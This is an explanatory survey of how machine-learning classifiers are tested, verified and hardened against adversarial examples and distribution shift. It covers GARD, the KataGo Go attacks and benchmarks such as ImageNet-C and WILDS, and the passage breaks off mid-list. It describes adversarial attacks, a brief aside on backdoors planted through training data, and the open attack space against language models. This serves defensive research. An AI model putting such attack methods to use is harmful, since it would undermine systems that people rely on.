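# Testing, proving and hardening: general methods for making machine-learning classifiers trustworthy

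## Why a good test score does not make a classifier trustworthy

A classifier is a learned function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, security firms to flag malware, car makers to recognise traffic signs, and AI companies to block harmful exchanges with chatbots. Many of these systems get almost every item right on their developers' tests but can still fail badly on inputs that are unusual, that come from a different source than the training data, or that somebody altered to cause an error. Three kinds of work address this problem. Testing is the search for failures, verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a stated range of inputs contains none, and hardening is changing the model or its surroundings so that it fails on fewer inputs.

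### What the test score measures

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) explains how engineers build a classifier. They first pick an architecture, which is a family of functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm then sets the parameters to make the prediction error small over a large collection of labelled examples, such as photographs of traffic signs labelled "stop" or "yield". The trained classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each class. The borders between these regions only approximate the true ones, because the examples are few compared with all possible images, the family of functions is limited and the optimisation is imperfect.

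Developers test a trained classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples kept out of training, and report its accuracy, the share it gets right. They hold these examples back because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Accuracy on held-out data is a fair estimate of accuracy in use, assuming that the test inputs and the inputs in later use are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, statistical theory can also bound how far off the estimate is likely to be.

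In practice the assumption often fails. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift, and even a small one can matter. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of a camera different from the one that took the training images, which can be enough to lower accuracy. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, add traffic signs under heavy snow when the training photographs come from a place where it rarely snows, and hospital patients whose demographics change over the years. They treat good performance on same-distribution data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They define a model as robust if changes to its input, from a stated domain of changes, do not push its performance below a stated tolerance. Calling a model robust is therefore meaningful only when both the domain and the tolerance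 are specified. The tolerance depends on the application, since a tool that supports clinical decisions has much less room for error than a spam filter.

Even with no shift, accuracy is an average over a sample of points. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. A test set of 10,000 images gives the model's answers for only those images, and no information about its answers for images that differ slightly from them. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a research post from the AI company DeepMind, gives an example. A network correctly classified a photograph of a sloth with over 99% confidence,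 then classified a second image, which differed from the first by at most 0.0078 in any pixel, as a race car, also with over 99% confidence.

### Attackers and what they may change

The second sloth image is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Such inputs are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology guide (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites work from 2004 on linear spam filters. According to the guide, two groups independently discovered an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013.

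Altering an input can change the correct answer. If a vandal paints over a stop sign until it really is a yield sign, the classifier should answer "yield". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of a wrong answer to an altered input. The answer may differ from the classifier's answer to the original input, from the altered input's true class, or from the original input's true class. These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the alteration is small, which is one reason researchers have concentrated on small alterations.

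A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read the answers. White-box access is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues justify as a way to measure a system against the worst case. Adversarial examples made for one model often cause errors in another too, so keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection.

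The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows the attacker to make. For images, researchers usually define it by a maximum distance from the original, and they mostly measure that distance in one of two ways.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so every one of the 3,072 values may move by up to eight brightness levels out of 255.
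- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add them up, take the root.

The choice of distance measure determines which changes are allowed. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of about 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. So an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows only the first change, while an L2 limit of 1 allows only the second.

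Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a given perturbation set. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains why the attack has to be stated. Ideally, evaluators would count the images for which no perturbation in the set causes an error, but they cannot search the whole set. Instead, they run a collection of strong attack algorithms and count the images on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound on the ideal figure, since a better algorithm might succeed where these did not. The paper includes a standard CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

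### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only school algebra to explain how such a small change can cut a network's accuracy from 95% to nothing. The simplest kind of classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below.

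Let there be *n* weights with an average size (ignoring signs) of *m*, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel whose weight is positive and brightens every pixel whose weight is negative, each by the full ε. No change is wasted, and the score falls by ε × *m* × *n*. For a CIFAR-10 image with weights averaging 0.01 in size and a limit of 8/255, that is

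8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Suppose the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function. It then gives an image with a score of 0.5 a 62% probability of being a cat. The change lowers the score to about −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the classifier no longer labels the image a cat. An image with a score of 3 would keep its label. The change matters only when it is large compared with the scores the classifier typically gives.

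Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. With equal-sized weights, the score typically moves by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less than in the worst case. This is why ordinary testing, even on noisy images, rarely finds such inputs. If the weights keep their size as images get larger, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the per-pixel limit stays fixed.

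Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images. Changing each pixel's value, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the altered digits.

### How far this explains deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for an attack to exploit. Designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. If the argument is right, an attack that treats the network as linear around the image and takes a single step should work. Such an attack made one network with no special protection misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that also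 support the argument.

There are serious objections, though, including the boundary tilting argument. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes how the argument's proponents built linear classifiers that are not sensitive to adversarial examples, so linearity alone cannot be enough to cause them. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) adds their observation that when linear classifiers do have adversarial examples, these look very different from the ones that affect deep networks.

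Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one exact linear rule in each small region of the input space and switch rules at the borders. Their algorithm finds every switch along the straight line between two inputs, which shows exactly how linear the network is there. They applied it to the neighbourhoods of test images and found that a basic assumption of the linear explanation was false for several networks. A single-step attack can still succeed on a network that isn't truly linear, because it only needs the slope at the original input to point roughly the right way.

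Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out a gap in their linear account. A large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists these changes, which a simple linear model cannot. The account therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why training so regularly produces a vulnerable function when resistant ones exist.

High dimension by itself is another candidate. One theorem that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review concerns a class of images spread over the space of all pixel values, where the classifier assigns that class less than half of the space. A randomly drawn member is either misclassified already or lies within L2 distance ε of an image that gets another answer, with probability at least

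1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. For a fixed average change per pixel, ε grows with the number of pixels and the probability approaches 1, provided U stays bounded. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the proviso by shrinking the same photographs to a series of resolutions. Real classes turned out to crowd into a share of the space that falls exponentially as resolution rises, so U explodes and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet adversarial examples did become easier to construct at higher resolution, across a range of architectures. The trend is well supported, then, and the tidy proof of it does not apply to real images.

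Newer explanations concern the features inside a network or the shape of its classes. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that this interference is enough to create adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that it compounds from layer to layer. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For the standard network above, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of the class, so it passes close to almost any image. Across 18 existing networks, those with smaller sets had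 higher robust accuracy. A toy model supports this correlation, but the size of the set may not be the cause.

As of mid-2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it an open question how much geometry, data and architecture each contribute to classifiers' failures. Because there is no agreed cause that developers can simply remove, they have to find out how a given classifier fails and limit the damage.

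### Finding failures and ruling them out

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot distinguished testing from verification in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, and much of the later work builds on that distinction. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave over a very broad range of conditions. Finding *n* failures in testing shows that at least *n* exist, but security requires some assurance of an upper limit, because an attacker can send inputs the tester never tried.

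Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 test images right, and an attack algorithm finds errors within the perturbation set for 300 of them. At least 300 images are therefore vulnerable, and all 1,000 might be. If a verification tool proves that 450 of the images keep their correct class throughout the set, the number of vulnerable images must be between 300 and 550. This range can be narrowed further by a stronger attack, which raises the lower bound, or a sharper proof, which reduces the upper one.

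Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." They also saw limits that better tools would not remove. A proof covers only specified neighbourhoods around specified images, and nobody can list every image the classifier will receive. The neighbourhoods are also small and somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose them because people agree that every image inside has the same class, but the full region in which a stop sign remains a stop sign is larger and has no simple formula.

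In 2019, Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind adopted programmers' usual definition of a bug as behaviour that is inconsistent with a specification. In machine learning, a specification is a precise statement of how outputs must relate to inputs. For example, it might require that the class stay the same when no pixel changes by more than 8/255, or that predictions obey a law of physics. The researchers set three tasks: testing efficiently whether a model meets its specifications, training models that meet them, and proving that a model meets them.

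They warned that many models which looked robust against weak attacks had shown essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. They also added training, a form of hardening, to the 2017 pair of testing and proof. They wanted training methods that do not depend on the tester's choice of attack. One such method calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs and trains the network to keep those limits acceptable. Their method of proof was sound, meaning that a successful proof rules out any violation within the stated set, but incomplete, because the calculation can be too loose to show that a safe model is safe. They conceded that people often find it hard to state precisely what correct behaviour is, and a proof cannot make up for a specification that leaves something out.

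Verification tools have since improved but have not replaced testing. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that many advances in defending machine learning against attacks are still empirical, adopted because they appear to work in practice, and that new attacks may defeat them.

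## The argument for defences that do not depend on one attack

Many defences are attack-specific, meaning they are designed or trained against one known attack or perturbation set. Researchers publish a way to fool a classifier, and developers change the classifier until that attack mostly fails, then report the new score.

1. The attacker chooses an attack after the defender has chosen a defence.
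2. A defence built for one attack lowers the error rate on that attack and does little against others.
3. The space of possible attacks is large, and the defender knows only part of it.
4. Therefore a score measured against known attacks overstates how safe the classifier will be in use.

### How well the premises hold

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker first commits to a procedure for making bad inputs, those inputs will have a statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can fit each input to the finished model, so there is no fixed pattern to learn.

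*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes a case where whoever moves second has the advantage, whether attacker or defender. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. A watermark is the same kind of trigger, planted by the model's owner to recognise stolen copies. Removing such a trigger is currently easier than planting one that lasts, which favours the defender in the case of backdoors and the thief in the case of watermarks. The argument's first premise is weaker when the two sides take repeated turns. A spam filter's owner sees yesterday's spam and can retrain today, so fast updating is a partial alternative to a general defence.

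There is good evidence for the second premise, but it doesn't always hold, so whether a defence carries over to other attacks has to be checked case by case. In 2018 the best defence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had survived many attacks that stayed within its limit of changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered only background pixels, which left the digits readable, robust accuracy fell to 0%. But *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) cites work on malware classifiers in which training against small, bounded changes did protect against realistic evasion.

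As for the third premise, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- An indistinguishable perturbation starts from an input the attacker did not choose, and no human may be able to notice the change.
- A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious as long as the content survives. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture, because their viewers will put up with it.
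- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks or sounds real to a person, such as an advertisement that triggers a voice assistant.
- A content-constrained input can be anything that delivers a payload, such as a spam message or a working piece of malware.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone does not care how odd the picture in front of the camera looks.

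In the last three cases, the attacker need not start from an original input. A perturbation set defined around test images therefore omits most of what these attackers can do.

The conclusion holds for any attacker who can use attacks outside the tested set. If an attacker is confined to the known attack, a well-measured score can be accurate. The argument does not show how large the overstatement is, but by 2018 three re-evaluations had together found 18 published defences to be less robust than first reported.

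### Three senses of "general"

A general defence is one meant to hold against attacks its designers did not specify. This can mean three quite different things.

A defence can be general across attack algorithms, meaning that it should hold for a fixed perturbation set however cleverly an attacker searches that set. It can also be general across perturbation sets, so that a classifier hardened against faint changes everywhere in an image also resists a sticker or a rotation. Finally, it can be general over all inputs, including those unlike anything in the training data.

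A defence that covers all inputs is hard even to define for an ordinary classifier, because some inputs have no correct class. Papernot describes a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model still has to pick one of the three when given the records of somebody who is merely nearsighted.

Work on traffic signs shows that a defence can be general across attack algorithms without being general across perturbation sets. Wu and colleagues hardened a sign classifier by adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches a perturbation set for the worst input and trains the model on it. This method is meant to protect against any algorithm that searches the same set. In their sets, every pixel could change by up to 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. They then simulated stickers on digital images of 40 stop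 signs, with patterns computed to cause an error.

Most versions of the hardened classifier did at best marginally better than the original, and the best one got under 50% of the signs right against the stronger attacks. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer, got slightly above 60%, nearly 40 points below its accuracy on clean signs. The training had worked, since the hardened models were much more robust to the bounded changes they had trained on. The problem was the mismatch between those changes and the ones a sticker makes. A sticker covers a small part of the sign but can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 levels.

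Wu and colleagues got a similar result for face recognition, using computed patterns inside eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels. They then trained models against a different perturbation set, in which the attacker may place a small rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with anything. These models were highly robust to both the frames and the stickers. The defence generalised across some perturbation sets because it was based on something many physical attacks do, which is cover part of the object. This result gives no reason to expect protection against a change in lighting, for example.

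### GARD, a government programme for general defences

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a four-year programme to develop general defences. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the announcement, said that existing defences targeted specific, pre-defined attacks and remained vulnerable to attacks they were not designed for. The programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, compared the kind of defence she wanted to the immune system, which defeats an attack and remembers it.

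DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), praised adversarial training for working against any algorithm that produces perturbations of a given kind, but objected that it protects only in one predetermined metric and is slow to train. So DARPA mainly wanted defences that work across different kinds of perturbation. It set three objectives: a theory of what makes machine-learning systems vulnerable, principled and general defence algorithms, and a way of testing defences in realistic scenarios. It refused to fund work aimed solely at specific attacks.

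Each test scenario was to specify a threat model and put constraints on both attacker and defender. Scenarios would vary in what the attacker knows, whether the input is an image, sound or video, and whether the attacker alters a digital file or a physical object. At least one evaluation in each phase had to take place in the physical world. To guard against conflicts of interest, teams that built defences could not also build the testbed.

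DARPA proposed two main scores. Let *N* be the accuracy with no attack, *P* the accuracy under attack with no defence, *B* the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defence, and *M* the accuracy under attack with the new one. Then

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the baseline = (M − P) / (B − P).

Suppose an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 5%, and the baseline defence brings it back to 30%. A new defence that reaches 70% recovers 0.72 of the lost accuracy (65/90) and 2.6 times as much as the baseline (65/25). That would have met the image targets of 0.7 and 2 for the second of three phases. The final targets were 0.95 and 3, so the same classifier would have needed more than 90.5% accuracy under attack. For sound and video, the final improvement target was 100. A defence that only restores lost accuracy can improve on the baseline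 that much only if the baseline recovers less than one percentage point, so DARPA evidently expected existing methods to be nearly useless for sound and video.

GARD tested defences only against published attacks, which was a weakness given the programme's aim. The research teams were not to invent new attacks. The testbed would add attacks as they appeared in the literature, so some would be new to the defenders. But even a wide range of published attacks is a milder test than an opponent who studies a particular defence and designs an attack for it.

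The best-documented results are tools. DARPA (2021) announced the release of Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks and lets researchers alter the scenario. The release also included the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models that predates GARD, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. Google Research provided a set of deliberately broken defences on which researchers could practise finding faults. Bruce Draper, who by then led the programme, wanted to raise the standard of evaluation. DARPA said that researchers often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, then found that even minor deviations defeated it.

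GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme that year and nothing for the next. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He gave no scores against the 2019 targets, and DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the four released products without any. The claim about defences therefore rests on his word, though anyone can examine the testing tools.

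A later DARPA programme, SABER, addresses the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield. Slides from DARPA (2025) describe these risks as unknown because nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in practice in operational settings. SABER aims to test whether better tools and techniques make red teams, groups that attack a system in order to assess it, more effective. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and limits the work to discriminative AI, which labels or sorts its inputs.

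### An experiment with Go programs

Go allows an unusually clean test of the argument, even though a Go program picks moves rather than labelling images. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose the game because it ought to favour the defender. The best programs are far stronger than any human, the rules limit the attacker to legal moves, and playing against an opponent is the whole task. The attack space is also fully specified, so nobody can blame a failure on a move the designers did not know was possible.

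Earlier researchers had found a strategy that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo doesn't detect in time. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, and a person can easily learn to defend against the strategy. Tseng and colleagues call it the cyclic attack and tested three defences against it.

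The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 set a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions that showed the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained an adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They wanted to test whether the convolutional design caused the blind spot.

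After each defence, they trained new adversaries against a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversaries could query the program's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the amount of search the defending program did per move, counted in "visits". KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | Adversaries known to the defender | Newly trained adversaries |
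| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions from the known attack | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91% came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture. Training that adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim. The other new adversaries in the table used variants of the cyclic attack. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to the program's training, the researchers trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

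These results support the second premise more strongly than one might expect. The defences failed against variants of the same attack that people find only subtly different and no harder to handle. The defences did help somewhat. The adversary that won 81% of games against the arms-race version won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 visits per move, and the attack that makes KataGo give stones away also weakened with more search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding it, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their arms race, the attacker used 18 times as much computing power as the defender, which limited how many attacks they could collect.

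No later work has clearly overturned the result. Tseng and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which a network with both convolutional and transformer parts was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. They suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

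### Objections to the argument

One objection is that "general" is not a usable target, because nobody can list all the attacks a defence should stop. The difficulty has grown with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a limit on pixel changes gives image researchers a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness and lets them compare methods. Any text might lead a language model to produce harmful output, so researchers almost always leave the attack space unbounded. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has shown no new weakness. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences under these conditions.

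Developers can measure how well a defence works beyond a single attack, although the objection is right that no test can establish generality over all inputs. They can test the defence on attacks held back from training, or measure the resources an attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues took the second approach in Go, using the computing power needed to train a winning adversary as one of their criteria. Like robust accuracy, this kind of measure is provisional, but it does not require a list of attacks.

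Narrow defences are sometimes enough. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter built to withstand a common trick, deliberately misspelling words typical of spam. The filter still made mistakes, but spammers were using that trick at the time, so stopping it was worth the effort. Papernot similarly argues that no real system is perfectly secure and that security is about making successful attacks harder. How far these points justify a narrow defence depends on whether something outside the defender's control limits the attacker. Malware has to keep working, but its writers do not have to keep to small changes in the features that a particular detector measures.

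The most damaging objection is to the focus of much of the research on small changes. Gilmer and colleagues identified more than fifty papers on defences against such changes, but could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The usual distance measures are also a poor guide to what people notice, since shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change.

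This seems right about attackers, and it counts against treating robustness to small changes as evidence of security, but not against general defences. If anything, it strengthens the third premise by showing how much lies outside the sets that researchers usually test. There are other reasons to study small changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had offered them as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the gap between people and machines in robustness to small changes as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. But by 2018 the best solutions came from training on the toy problem directly, and they did not seem to carry over. In 2025 Rando and colleagues still considered the toy problem largely unsolved.

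Finally, making a defence more general may reduce accuracy. In the face-recognition experiment by Wu and colleagues, the adversarially trained models that best resisted the eyeglass frames lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and still fell below 40% under strong attack. Hardening a model against one kind of attack can also weaken it against another. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one. A defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier.

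Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened model did better overall than the undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that the number of possible errors usually matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

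A trade-off with accuracy cannot be the only obstacle to defending a model. Tseng and colleagues note that playing Go well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack, yet all three of their defences failed there too.

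## Testing on ordinary, shifted and rare inputs

The simplest test of a classifier is to run it on inputs drawn at random and count the errors. Suppose it makes none in *n* tests. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a classifier that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

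(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. A classifier with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

After 3,000 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a classifier that handles ten million requests a day would make 10,000 errors a day. The developer would need 30 million passes in a row to lower the bound to one error a day. One failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

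Published evaluations often fall well short of such numbers. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that looked for one kind of misbehaviour in an OpenAI model and found none in 2,800 runs. By the same formula, the true rate could be about one in 930.

Like any held-out test score, the bound also depends on inputs being drawn independently from one shared distribution. So 3,000 slight variations on ten questions provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests, and after a distribution shift the bound no longer applies to the inputs in use, however large *n* is.

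### Rebuilt, corrupted and real-world test sets

One way to check how well a classifier's score carries over to new data is to collect a new test set by the same procedure as the old one and compare the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

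Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which in ImageNet's case wiped out about five years of progress. Yet the order of the classifiers barely changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old. For CIFAR-10 it is

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

A network that scored 95.9% on the old images should therefore score about 89.4% on the new ones, and it actually scored 89.7%.

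Chance cannot explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one percentage point either way. The results also count against overfitting to the test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade. If that had inflated the scores, the later models, which benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals, despite their efforts to match them. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

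In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to the way Recht's team had matched images, which was by the share of crowd workers who agreed with the label. That share is a noisy measurement when each image has only a few workers, so selecting on it let in images that were harder than their measured agreement suggested. After correcting for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The classifiers are therefore less brittle than the first result suggested, but their accuracy scores depend heavily on small choices in data collection. The ranking of models is much more stable than the scores.

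Corruption benchmarks create a shift on purpose. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Because some kinds are harder than others, the score compares each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

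corruption error = classifier's total error over the five levels / AlexNet's total error over the same levels.

If a classifier gets 50% of foggy images wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the corruption error for fog is 62.5%. The final score is the mean over all 15 kinds of corruption. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, scored 76.7%, compared with AlexNet's 100%, but it also makes fewer errors on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, they found almost no change from AlexNet to the ResNets. They also found that one defence against adversarial examples helped with corrupted images, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

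Scores have improved a lot since then. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reported a mean corruption error of 28.2% for a large vision model. But such a score covers only the kinds of damage in the benchmark. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no hidden objects, shifted images or rotations.

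Neither approach captures the shifts that occur when a system moves to a new place. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* to test classifiers under such shifts. It is a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, years or groups of users. In one, a classifier detects tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes. A standard network trained on slides from three hospitals got 93.2% right on further slides from those hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Koh and colleagues found a substantial gap on every dataset, and the methods then available for handling shift did not close it.

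Knowing what differs between sites helps more. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) randomised features that vary between sites but do not affect the answer, such as the colour of the stain on a slide. This improved on the best earlier results by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points on three tasks, two of them from WILDS. The method requires somebody to identify the difference in advance. Otherwise, developers have to rely on detecting drift once the system is running.

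### Tests without labelled answers

All these tests need a correct label for every image, which people usually have to supply. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, needs only a rule about how a change in the input should affect the answer.

Suppose a tester has 2,000 unlabelled photographs of road signs and darkens each by 20%. Darkening does not turn one sign into another, so the classifier should assign both versions the same class. If it assigns different classes in 60 pairs, at least one class in each of those pairs is wrong, so the tester has found at least 60 errors without knowing what any of the signs were. Other edits should change the class. The mirror image of a "keep left" sign is a "keep right" sign, so a classifier that assigns "keep left" to both is wrong about one of them.

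In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to networks that steer cars. A photograph of a road has no single correct steering angle, but adding fog or rain to the picture should not change the network's steering angle much. They found thousands of violations in three networks that had done well in a public competition.

In the road-sign example, the classifier could be wrong about both pictures in any of the other 1,940 pairs without the test detecting it. The method also needs a rule that is true for every input. The rule that turning an image upside down doesn't change its correct label works for photographs of cats, but fails for a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9.

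Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the approach to language in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a tool called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or ignoring irrelevant names, and writes tests for each one. The tests take three forms, which the researchers tried out on a commercial classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral:

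- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. The researchers filled in the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" to make sentences like "I can't say I recommend the food", which should come out negative. The classifier failed on 76.4% of them.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing one city with another in messages to an airline, for example "Chicago" with "Dallas", changed the classifier's answer in 20.8% of cases.
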